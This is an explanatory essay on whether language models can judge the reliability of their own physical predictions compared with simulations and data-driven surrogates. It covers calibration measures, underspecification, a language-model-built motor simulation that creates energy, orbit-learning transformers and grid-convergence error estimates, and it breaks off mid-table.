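# Can language models judge their own predictions where physics simulations and data-driven models cannot?

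## The argument and the terms it depends on

Scientists and engineers use computer models to predict how physical systems behave, such as how air flows over a wing, how fast an alloy corrodes in molten salt, or how readily a molecule dissolves. These models can be wrong, and their users want to know when. Some researchers now use large language models, the networks behind chatbots, to make the same kinds of predictions. Unlike with the older tools, users can ask a language model in ordinary words how far to trust the answer it has just given. Does its reply carry any information about the quality of the prediction, and if so, could the older tools have provided the same information?

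Shock waves make a good test case. A shock is a very thin front, like the one ahead of a supersonic aircraft, where the pressure and density of a gas jump almost at once. Conventional simulations solve the equations of gas motion in small time steps, which is slow, so engineers often replace them with a surrogate, a neural network trained on the simulation's results. In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) trained a surrogate on 500 simulated gas flows. It ran 26 times as fast as the simulation on the same processor when predicting 64 time steps ahead. They describe such surrogates as failing silently at shocks, because the network returns plausible values everywhere and nothing in its output marks where they are wrong.

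The network has often smoothed the jump away. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) explains why this happens in a surrogate that predicts the air density around a hypersonic vehicle from the angle at which the vehicle meets the air. The shock moves when the angle changes. It fills only a small part of the computational mesh, so evenly spread training points rarely land on it and the overall training error hardly depends on it. A network that receives only spatial coordinates then averages neighbouring shock positions into a smeared front.

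Averaging is the expected result when a network is trained to minimise squared error and cannot locate a shock exactly. Suppose the density is 4 behind the shock and 1 ahead of it, and the shock could be anywhere between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6. If every position is equally likely, the mean density minimises the expected squared error at each point, and it falls in a straight line from 4 to 1 across the interval. The line looks reasonable on a plot, but at x = 0.5 the network returns 2.5, a density found nowhere in the gas. The error there is 1.5 whichever side of the shock the point is on.

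Other surrogates have the same weakness. *Neural Field Ensembles for Aerodynamic Surface Prediction* (2026) describes the network that won a 2025 challenge on predicting pressure and friction over an aircraft. The network closely matches the reference simulation over most of the surface, but its errors are largest at shocks and where the flow separates. Changing the surrogate's design does not obviously help. According to *Spatio-temporal, multi-field deep learning of shock propagation in meso-structured media* (2025), methods that build the flow from a fixed set of linear patterns smear moving jumps, and spectral methods, which build it from waves, blur the front or add ripples beside it. In *Towards scalable surrogate models based on Neural Fields* (2025), the predicted shock is too far upstream near the wing root and too far downstream near the tip. The same paper warns that high-fidelity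 simulations, the standard against which surrogates are judged, often differ from experiments in where they place a shock.

### Three kinds of predictor

A physics-based model computes its predictions from physical equations, usually by numerical simulation. For instance, the user writes down equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, adds boundary conditions and material constants, and runs a solver to find the flow or temperature that satisfies them. The constants have a meaning outside the program. In *How Science Works*, Highfield (2026) quotes the computational scientist Peter Coveney: "In physics-based models, the parameters represent some kind of mechanism."

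A data-driven model gets the relation between its inputs and outputs by being fitted to examples. Pathik (2026), in *Data-Driven Modeling of Molten Chloride Corrosion Using Static Test Data*, collected 291 published corrosion tests and fitted a blend of decision-tree models to them. The inputs include the composition of the alloy and the salt, the temperature, the exposure time and a score for how thoroughly the laboratory had purified the salt. The output is a corrosion rate, and the model accounts for about 85% of the variation in that rate on tests held out of the fitting. The model contains no equation for how metal dissolves. Pathik contrasts it with physics-based methods, which can show whether a reaction is thermodynamically favourable but have trouble using that to predict a rate across many alloys and salts. Surrogates are also data-driven models, but their examples come from a simulation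 instead of a laboratory.

A language model has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. To predict physical quantities with one, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, put examples in the prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. The prompt gives the model the role of a chemist, lists between 30 and 1,000 molecules in a standard text notation with the measured value beside each, and then gives a new molecule. The model replies with a predicted value and a one-sigma uncertainty. The prompt explains that the measured value should fall within the prediction plus or minus the uncertainty about 68% of the time.

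In *Scale-Dependent Input Representation and Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Materials Property Prediction*, Ozawa, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) fine-tuned two Llama models on about 125,000 crystals and measured confidence by the probability that the model assigned to the digits of its answer. This probability is available for every output without a separate question. Many conventional networks also produce probabilities, so the case for language models depends mainly on the confidence they write out when asked.

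### The argument in four steps

No published source appears to state the argument whole. Its parts come from separate literatures, on simulation software, surrogates, language models in chemistry, and forecasting. Put together, they run as follows:

1. A physics-based or data-driven model returns an output for any input it can process.
2. Nothing in that output shows whether the model captures the physics.
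3. A language model holds general knowledge of the domain, and a user can ask it about its own answer.
4. So a language model can supply the warning that the other models lack.

Step 1 is close to a plain fact about software. Many solver failures leave no trace in the result, although some cause a crash. *Exploring Logistic Functions as Robust Alternatives to Hill Functions* (2025) describes a failure of the first kind in models of gene regulation, which raise a concentration to a power. If the solver overshoots to a slightly negative concentration and the power is not a whole number, the result is a complex number, and the computed path has no biological meaning from then on. The solver logs a warning but still returns a well-formed function. A program that queries this function beyond the end of the computed path gets an extrapolation, which can include negative concentrations, and no error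 message. A few well-documented cases like this are enough to support step 1.

Step 2 is a stronger claim, and it depends on what counts as output. If output means only the numbers a simulation produces, *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports it well. The researchers had three language models write input files for MOOSE, a widely used simulation program, from 220 descriptions of physical problems. Of the files that ran, between 41% and 60%, depending on the language model, encoded a different problem from the one described. In a subset that the researchers solved, 56 of 63 faulty files gave a solution more than 1% away from the reference. Checking only that the program had run would have caught none of these mistakes. They could be detected from the input files, however. Song and colleagues did so without looking at the solutions, using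 a program that reads the equations from the input file and compares them with the intended ones.

Conventional models can also come with error estimates. Highfield describes how simulation specialists check their code, compare the model with reality and put error bars on its predictions, and reports that comparable methods for neural networks are difficult to scale to the size of today's networks. Error estimates work better for smaller models. Pathik reports well-calibrated intervals around predicted corrosion rates, and Lakshmanan and Chopra extract from their surrogate a map whose values tend to be large where the surrogate's errors are large. Step 2 therefore needs both tests of how good such built-in error estimates are, including where they fail, and cases in which a model predicts accurately with the wrong mechanism.

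A defender of the argument can reasonably reply to these examples that built-in error estimates work within the model's own assumptions. Rerunning a simulation with a thousand different parameter values leaves its equations unchanged, and intervals based on past corrosion tests describe future tests only if those tests are similar. A language model is trained on much more than any single model's equations, including textbooks, reports of failed experiments, and disputes about where particular approximations fail. If asked for a corrosion rate, it might lower its confidence because the prompt omits how the laboratory purified the salt. That would be sensible, since the purification score was the dominant input in Pathik's model. This is the strongest form of the argument, and it depends mostly on step 3.

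There is evidence that language models have relevant background knowledge and that it helps them predict. In *Large language models predicting the corrosion inhibition efficiency of magnesium dissolution modulators*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2025) had data on only 75 compounds and their effect on the corrosion of a magnesium alloy. A small neural network could learn only from those data. General language models could also draw on what chemists have written about the molecules and about corrosion in iron and aluminium, and the best of them predicted more accurately than the network when given the same number of examples. The general models included GPT-4o and o1, which are now well out of date. ChemLLM, a smaller language model trained specially on chemistry, failed almost completely. Busch and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the molecules and the problem is not enough for accurate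 prediction.

The other half of step 3, that a user can ask, has been studied for longer. *Language Models Mostly Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, had models propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. It found encouraging calibration on a range of tasks, and larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. An unmeasured corrosion rate is a harder case, because no text contains the answer. So step 3 needs evidence that a model uses its knowledge of a field both to make a particular prediction and to judge it.

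The conclusion, step 4, is appealing largely because of an analogy with human experts. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments, people's confidence ratings matched their accuracy well. If a chemist's doubts are informative, the doubts expressed by a model trained on chemists' writing may be too. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) points out that human forecasters record their confidence, see how their predictions turn out and correct their habits, whereas a language model generally has no such history. The analogy therefore still needs to be tested by experiment, using quantities whose values the model has not memorised and judging conventional models on the same cases. In their study of molecules, Busch and colleagues found that language models' stated uncertainties ranked the errors weakly, about as well as the uncertainties of conventional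 models did.

Step 4 does not quite follow from steps 1 to 3. Step 2 concerns whether a model captures the physics, but a language model, when asked, gives a probability or an error bar, and a good error bar is not the same as a correct mechanism.

### Error, confidence and mechanism

The error of a prediction is its difference from the true or measured value, $e_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i$, where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $y_i$ the measurement. Computing it requires the measurement. Predictive uncertainty is the spread or probability that a model assigns to its own prediction, so it is available as soon as the model makes the prediction. In the shock example, the error at x = 0.5 has a size of 1.5. The predictive uncertainty would be the error bar on the predicted value of 2.5, which an ordinary surrogate does not provide.

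Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often its predictions turn out right. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a system that looks for disease in images of the retina. If the system is calibrated, eight of every ten images to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease do show disease. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so a single prediction cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

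Error ranking is the degree to which less confident predictions have larger errors, regardless of the confidence values themselves. It matters when deciding which predictions to check first.

A model has mechanistic adequacy if it represents the processes that produce the outcome, and so holds when conditions change. A model without it has structural error, which comes from wrong or missing equations or mechanisms. Better parameter values cannot fix this error. For example, a network could place the shock correctly at every angle in its training data without representing the conservation laws that determine where the shock goes.

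Two common measures apply to predictions that are simply right or wrong. Let $p_i$ be the confidence in prediction $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between them over $n$ predictions:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a confidence of 50% on everything earns 0.25.

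The expected calibration error looks at calibration alone. Sort the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, so that bin $B_m$ might hold everything between 80% and 90%. In each bin, compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that were right, and weight the gap by the number of predictions in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

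A predicted temperature or solubility is never exactly right, so numerical predictions need other measures. Interval coverage is the share of measured values that fall inside the stated interval, from $l_i$ to $u_i$:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For one-sigma intervals and normally distributed errors, coverage should be near 68%. Much lower coverage means the error bars are too short, and much higher coverage means they are too long.

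Spearman rank correlation measures error ranking. Rank the predictions by stated uncertainty $\sigma_i$, rank them again by absolute error $|e_i|$, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of prediction $i$. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Ties are common because language models often give round numbers. When there are ties, $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. A value of 1 means that ranking by uncertainty and ranking by error give the same order, and a value near 0 means that the uncertainties don't help find the large errors. Even an ideal $\sigma_i$ would normally give a $\rho$ below 1, because a prediction with a wide error bar can still be close to the truth by luck.

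A model can score perfectly on rank correlation and fail completely on coverage, or the reverse. If four predictions have stated uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and actual errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rank correlation is 1, but no measurement falls inside its interval. A model that attaches the same error bar to every prediction can reach exactly 68% coverage if the bar has the right length, but it gives no ranking.

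### Two forecasters

The same split appears with right-or-wrong predictions. Two forecasters each make 100 predictions and get 60 right. The first gives 60% confidence every time. The second gives 95% on the 60 predictions that turn out right and 90% on the 40 that turn out wrong.

The first forecaster's Brier score is 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24. The confidence equals the success rate, so the calibration error is zero. The second forecaster's Brier score is 0.6 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.90 − 0)² = 0.0015 + 0.324, or about 0.33, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39. The choice of bins can noticeably change the calibration error. The 0.39 assumes that 90% and 95% fall into separate bins. In a single bin, the average confidence would be 93% and the success rate 60%, so the error would be 0.33.

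The AUROC is a common measure of how well confidence ranks predictions that are either right or wrong. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Uninformative confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| | Always 60% | 95% when right, 90% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions right | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
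| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.39 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share right among the 60 most confident | 60% on average | 100% |

The last row is a case of selective prediction, which means using only the predictions a model is most certain of and measuring or discarding the rest. The badly calibrated forecaster is far more useful for this, even though the other has the better Brier score. The Brier score penalises poor calibration and rewards confidence that separates right predictions from wrong ones, and here the penalty (0.33) outweighs the reward (0.24).

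The two defects also differ in how easily a user can repair them. If past results show that a forecaster was always right when it said 95% and always wrong when it said 90%, the user can replace those numbers with 100% and 0% and have a perfect forecaster. Relabelling can't help with a forecaster who says 60% every time, because every prediction has the same number. A model that ranks its errors well but states poor probabilities is therefore a better starting point than one with the opposite fault, as long as the past results still apply to new cases.

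Whether it still applies depends on how the model arrives at its predictions. None of these measures captures that, because each is calculated only from predictions, confidences and outcomes. Suppose one model works out corrosion rates from the chemistry of the salt, and another has learned which laboratories tend to report high rates. If both give the same predictions with the same confidence on the same 100 tests, they get the same scores on every measure in the table. Their predictions diverge when a laboratory changes how it purifies its salt.

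## How a model can predict well and have the physics wrong

Two corrosion models can match on every test and still work in different ways, because a set of measurements rarely contains enough information to single out one model. The early weeks of an epidemic show how this happens. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, simulated an outbreak with a standard model that divides a population of $N$ people into $S$ who can still catch the disease, $I$ who have it and $R$ who have recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

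$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone can still catch the disease, so $S$ is close to $N$ and the equation reduces to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

Infections then grow exponentially, and the case counts determine only the growth rate, $\beta - 1/D$. If that rate is 0.2 per day, a disease with $\beta = 0.25$ and $D = 20$ fits the counts, and so does one with $\beta = 1.2$ and $D = 1$. About 48% of the population have the disease at the peak if people stay infectious for 20 days, compared with about 1.5% if they stay infectious for one day.

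When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by computer, they also got forecasts that matched the early data equally well but had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The forecast depended on the starting guess for $D$. The equations were exactly right in this experiment, because they had generated the data.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. Something unrelated to the problem, such as the random numbers that start the training, then determines which model the user gets. The researchers trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in those random numbers. On ordinary test images, the networks' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with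 a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of how accurate it would be on damaged ones.

Underspecification is a different problem from a misleading dataset. As an example of a misleading dataset, D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious ones. Using the ink improves the test score, so good training leads the network to use it. In an underspecified problem, a network with the right structure would score as well as the others, but nothing in the training favors it.

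Simulations built on physical equations can be underspecified too, and hydrologists described this difficulty much earlier in models of rivers and soils. Beven (2002), in *Towards a coherent philosophy for modelling the environment*, called it equifinality and applied the term to a model's structure as well as its parameter values. Beven (2006), in *A Manifesto for the Equifinality Thesis*, argued that hydrologists should take more seriously the possibility that several models of one system are acceptable. In an advance version of the essay, Beven (2005) warned that searching for a single optimum can sidestep the question of which models are acceptable. The alternative is to draw many parameter sets at random, run the model with each, and score each run by whether its results stay within acceptable limits.

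### A motor that creates energy

In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) had language models build simulations of devices from a short description and some measurements. One device was an electric drive, in which a battery powers a direct-current motor that turns a load against a brake. The only measurements were the battery current and the output shaft speed. The data came from a hidden reference simulation with sensor noise added, so the right answer was known.

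One language model produced a simulation of a motor that fitted the measurements almost perfectly, even though the simulated motor puts out more energy than it takes in. The simulation's residual, the typical gap between its curves and the measurements, was at most 1.03 times the sensor noise in all four experiments the language model was given, including one it was told not to fit. The simulation also passed five further experiments that the language model never saw.

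The electrical side of the motor obeys

$$V = R\,i + L\,\frac{di}{dt} + k_e\,\omega$$

where $V$ is the battery voltage, $i$ the current, $R$ the resistance, $L$ the inductance and $\omega$ the speed of the motor. The last term is there because a turning motor also acts as a generator and produces a voltage that opposes the battery. The mechanical side obeys

$$\tau = k_t\,i$$

where $\tau$ is the torque. The torque works against the brake, the friction and the inertia of the moving parts, and the balance among them sets the speed.

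In a motor with permanent magnets, $k_e$ and $k_t$ are the same number. Conservation of energy requires this, as multiplying the voltage equation by the current shows:

$$V i = R\,i^2 + L\,i\,\frac{di}{dt} + k_e\,\omega\,i$$

The left side is the power from the battery. Part of it heats the resistance and part goes into the magnetic field. The rest, $k_e\,\omega\,i$, goes into the coupling that turns electrical power into mechanical power, and $\tau\omega = k_t\,i\,\omega$ comes out. The coupling neither stores nor loses energy, so these two powers are equal, and $k_e = k_t$.

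The software library had a ready-made coupling with one constant. The language model built its own coupling with two constants and fitted them separately. It got $k_t = 1.158$, within 1% of the reference value of 1.15, and $k_e = 0.614$, which is far too low.

The measurements allow this because they don't include the voltage. Divide every term of the voltage equation by a constant $c$:

$$\frac{V}{c} = \frac{R}{c}\,i + \frac{L}{c}\,\frac{di}{dt} + \frac{k_e}{c}\,\omega$$

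Dividing an equation by a constant leaves its solutions unchanged, so a motor with all four electrical values divided by $c$ draws the same current at the same speed. The torque equation is unchanged, so the same current gives the same torque and the shaft turns exactly as before. The battery's voltage falls as it discharges, but its charge depends only on the current, so the whole discharge curve can shrink by the same factor. Only the ratio of $k_t$ to $k_e$ changes, from 1 to $c$.

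In the delivered simulation, the electrical values were too low by a factor of about 1.87. The table applies that factor to the reference motor at a steady speed, where $di/dt = 0$, so the inductance has no effect. The battery voltage of 250 V is a round number within the reference battery's range.

| | Reference motor | Voltage equation divided by 1.87 |
|---|---|---|
| Battery voltage | 250 V | 134 V |
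| Resistance | 0.50 Ω | 0.27 Ω |
| $k_e$ | 1.15 | 0.615 |
| $k_t$ | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Current (measured) | 40 A | 40 A |
| Motor speed (measured through the gear) | 200 rad/s | 200 rad/s |
| Electrical power into the coupling | 9.2 kW | 4.9 kW |
| Mechanical power out | 9.2 kW | 9.2 kW |

Over the 20 seconds of the first experiment, the delivered simulation drew 31.4 kJ of electrical energy and produced 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy, with no source for the extra 27.8 kJ.

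More data of the same kind can't reveal the fault. The two motors in the table give the same current and speed under any brake torque, so both would fit further brake tests equally well, even with perfect sensors. A model with the wrong mechanism would still predict current and speed accurately, and narrow error bars on those predictions would be justified. A different kind of information would distinguish the motors immediately, such as a voltmeter reading, a resistance from the data sheet, or a comparison of the power entering and leaving the coupling.

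In other cases, the data favour one explanation even though both fit well. For the same drive, a model with constant friction torque and one with drag that grows with speed both have errors within 1.03 times the noise level. A statistical comparison over about 14,000 data points clearly favours the drag model, but a user who accepts any fit close to the noise would accept either.

The error in the simulated motor starts to matter when someone uses the simulation to predict something new. It would put the battery's energy use at roughly half the true figure. It would also get the speed wrong if an engineer replaced the battery with a 300 V one and entered that voltage. If the load still drew 40 A, the reference motor would turn at 243 rad/s, but the simulation with the reduced values would predict 470 rad/s.

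### Orbits without gravity

A reader can find the two constants in the motor simulation, but a neural network has millions of parameters with no physical names, so researchers have to test what it has learned indirectly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. The network received the planets' positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones.

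The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on solar systems it had not seen. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

Vafa and colleagues compare this with Johannes Kepler, who could predict where planets would be by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force law that also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, they trained it further on a small number of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. This should be easy for a network that already uses masses and distances, but the predicted forces were poor.

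They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and looked for a formula behind the predicted forces, using symbolic regression, a program that searches for an equation to match a set of numbers. The correct answer is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. On five different samples of solar systems the program returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple prediction method, and the same program recovered Newton's law from its output all five times.

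The experiment shows that the network's force predictions did not follow an inverse-square law, or any single law across the samples. These formulas should not be taken as evidence that the network had learned a different law of gravity, because symbolic regression will return some odd expression when applied to poor predictions.

The test may also be unfair, because the force depends on the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects the planet's orbit around a much heavier star, so positions alone reveal little about it. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by supplying two true force values for each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but the resulting formula, $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, was still wrong.

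Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict well without the underlying state. They trained networks on lists of moves and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. Training to predict the next move had preserved enough information about the board to determine which moves were legal. Predicting a planet's next position may likewise require only the shape and timing of its orbit.

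Unlike the orbit network, language models were trained on text that states Newton's law many times. In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten true force values, and asked them to predict the rest without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models are now old, but the result shows that a model can have a law in its training text and still not apply it to unlabelled numbers.

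### Language models in invented worlds

A language model can also state in words the law it proposes, so researchers can grade the law separately from the predictions. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models this way in 22 simulated worlds whose physics differs from our own. In one world, gravity weakens exponentially with distance. In another, the force keeps switching between attraction and repulsion, and a third contains invisible matter. The language model places particles, chooses when to measure them and receives noisy positions. After at most 16 rounds, it submits a program that predicts the motion and a short explanation of the physics. Wiemann and colleagues tested the program on new particles, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the explanation from 0 to 1 using a rubric written by experts.

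The lowest prediction error and the best explanations came from different models:

| | Prediction error (relative to the variance of the motion) | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.002 | 0.59 ± 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.61 ± 0.03 |

The difference in explanation scores is smaller than the uncertainty on either score, so it could easily be chance. It is safer to say that GPT-5.5 had a fifth of the error and no better explanations. The effect of extra experiments is clearer evidence. After four rounds, GPT-5.5's prediction error kept falling, but its explanations did not improve significantly. Claude Opus 4.7's predictions and explanations both improved up to 16 rounds. The grader belongs to the same family as Claude Opus 4.7, which might have helped that model, but it scored GPT-5.5's explanations higher when the models had only two, four or eight rounds.

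Individual runs show how a model can keep a wrong law. In the world where the force keeps reversing, Claude Opus 4.7 guessed from the particles' early motion that the force was a steady attraction. It then ran even shorter experiments, in which the reversal was too slow to detect, and confidently submitted the wrong law after five rounds. In another run, the same model measured for longer and found the reversal. In the world with invisible matter, neither of the two leading models ever proposed that something unseen was there. Claude Opus 4.7 increased the pull of the visible particles until its law matched the motion far away, much as the motor simulation compensated for a wrong constant with a wrong voltage. In one run, it measured an acceleration 6.7 times too large for its law and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion.

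The explanation scores also need some caution. In one world, the force comes from a fractional Laplacian, a generalisation of the equation behind ordinary gravity. The language model Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law that predicted the motion almost perfectly, but its explanation got only half marks because it did not identify the generalised equation. But in two dimensions, a fractional Laplacian of order one half gives exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of $1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.16. The submitted law's constant was 0.17, so the law may well have been right.

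### When prediction is enough

Many users don't need the mechanism. The orbit network would be enough for someone who only wants to know where a planet will be next month, and the motor model that creates energy correctly predicts the current that this particular drive will draw. Held-out testing supports such uses. D'Amour and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing a model's overall performance on future data from the same source as the training data.

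The guarantee applies only to the quantities tested, and only while conditions stay the same. Frochte and Schmidt fitted a general-purpose model with no physical components to data from a mass on a spring. Within the tested range, it was about as accurate as simulations built from physical components. They then increased either the mass or the spring's stiffness by half. The general-purpose model's error rose to about 300 times the sensor noise, while the error of the component-based simulations stayed close to the noise once the matching parameter was updated. A user who knows about such a change can refit the model to new data, but only if the changed device exists, and designers often have to predict how a device will behave before anyone has built it.

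D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in images from four types of camera, varying only the random starting values in the last stage of training. Two of these networks had nearly identical calibration on all four types, but markedly different calibration on images from a fifth type that neither had encountered in training. A clinic using the fifth type could not have learned from the results on the first four which network's probabilities to trust.

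## What physics simulations and data-driven models can say about their own errors

Step 2 of the argument holds that nothing in a conventional model's output shows whether the model captures the physics. Engineers and statisticians do have several ways to estimate the error in that output. These methods compare either versions of the same model with each other or the model with past measurements, so they can only detect errors that show up as differences in those comparisons.

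### Refining the grid

A flow simulation divides space into cells and computes one pressure, density and velocity for each, so its result differs from the exact solution of its own equations. This difference, the discretisation error, shrinks as the cells shrink. In a second-order method it is roughly proportional to the square of the cell width $h$:

$$f(h) \approx f_0 + C h^2$$

Here $f(h)$ is a computed result such as a drag coefficient, $f_0$ is the result for infinitely small cells, and $C$ is an unknown constant. Two runs are enough to find both unknowns. Suppose a coarse grid gives 1.040 and a grid twice as fine gives 1.010. Halving the cell width divides the error by four, so the difference of 0.030 between the runs is three times the error on the fine grid. That error is therefore about 0.010, and the exact solution is about 1.000. Engineers call this Richardson extrapolation. For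 cells that are $r$ times smaller and a method of order $p$, the formula is

$$\text{error on the fine grid} \approx \frac{f_{\text{coarse}} - f_{\text{fine}}}{r^p - 1}$$

The estimate depends on the method's order. If the method were only first-order, the same two results would imply an error of 0.030 and an exact solution of 0.980. A third grid, twice as coarse as the first, can show which order is correct, because it should give 1.160 if the method is second-order and 1.100 if it is first-order.

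NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial hosted by NASA, works through a real calculation of the share of the air's pressure that a supersonic inlet preserves. Three successively finer grids gave 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The second change is 3.4 times smaller than the first, instead of the four times expected at second order, which corresponds to an order of convergence of 1.79. Extrapolation gives 0.9713, with an error band of about 0.1% that includes a safety factor of 1.25.

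The formula assumes a smooth solution, so it is invalid near a shock, although the NPARC Alliance tutorial recommends it for quantities computed from the whole flow. The formula is also accurate only when the grids are fine enough for the error to shrink at a steady rate (Phillips and Roy, 2014).

Even a perfect refinement study measures only how far a simulation is from the exact solution of the equations the user chose. Suppose a simulation of a ball falling 100 m from rest leaves out air resistance. As the time steps shrink, the computed impact speed converges on 44.3 m/s and the estimated error goes to zero. If drag grows with the square of the speed and the real ball has a terminal speed of 40 m/s, it lands at 33.6 m/s, so the simulation is wrong by 10.7 m/s however small the steps are. The motor model that creates energy would also converge.

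### Running a forecast many times

Weather forecasters face a different uncertainty, because nobody knows the exact present state of the atmosphere. They therefore run a model many times from slightly different starting states. This set of runs is called an ensemble, and the standard deviation among the runs is its spread. The forecast is insensitive to the starting state where the spread is small, and uncertain where it is large.

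To find out whether the spread is the right size, forecasters compare it with the actual error over many past forecasts. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) defines the spread–skill ratio as

$$\text{SSR} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average variance among the runs}}{\text{mean squared error of the runs' average}}}$$

with a small correction for the limited number of runs. If the real weather behaves like one more run of the ensemble, the ratio should be 1. A ratio below 1 usually means that the ensemble is overconfident.

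Good ensembles have a ratio close to 1. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that the ratio for the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble is within a few percent of 1 from the third day on, for every variable examined except temperature near the ground. Machine-learned ensembles can match this. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes a network with 68.9 million parameters, small by current standards, whose ratio averages 0.99 over forecasts of one to ten days.

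Some data-driven ensembles misjudge their own errors. *HRRRCast* (2025) describes a machine-learned regional forecast whose spread is, on average, about 0.6 times its error. If its errors were normally distributed, a one-sigma interval would contain the real weather about 45% of the time instead of 68%. That ensemble varied only the random noise inside the network, and its developers plan to vary the starting state as well. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) finds that the spread of GenCast, a forecasting network from Google DeepMind, is mostly too large.

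*Lost in Latent Space* (2025) points out that a perfect forecast must have a ratio of 1, but that an imperfect one can have it too. Suppose an ensemble has a spread of 2 degrees and a typical error of 1 degree on calm days, and a spread of 1 degree and a typical error of 2 degrees on stormy days. If half the days are calm, the average variance and the mean squared error are both 2.5, so the ratio is 1 even though the spread is smallest when the error is largest.

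Error estimates are unusually easy to check in weather forecasting. The outcome of each forecast is known within days, so developers can adjust the spread of their predictions using thousands of results from similar conditions. A designer who simulates an unbuilt reactor a thousand times also gets a spread of predictions, but has no such record to compare it with.

### A term for the missing physics

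In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed including the model's own shortcomings in the equation. They wrote a measurement $y$ as

$$y = \eta(x,\theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the simulation, $x$ the conditions of the experiment, $\theta$ the physical constants to be estimated and $\varepsilon$ the measurement noise. The discrepancy $\delta(x)$ is the difference between reality and the simulation when the constants have their true values. As *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) explains, they represented it with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve that is fitted to data and has its own error bars.

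O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows why the term is needed, using a machine that turns effort $x$ into work. The simulation says that work is $\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency at low effort, and its true value is 0.65. Friction makes the real output $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$, which falls increasingly short of the straight line. Fitting the line without a discrepancy term, to measurements with efforts between 0.1 and 4, gives the following estimates:

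| Measurements | Estimated $\beta$ | Stated uncertainty | Distance from 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
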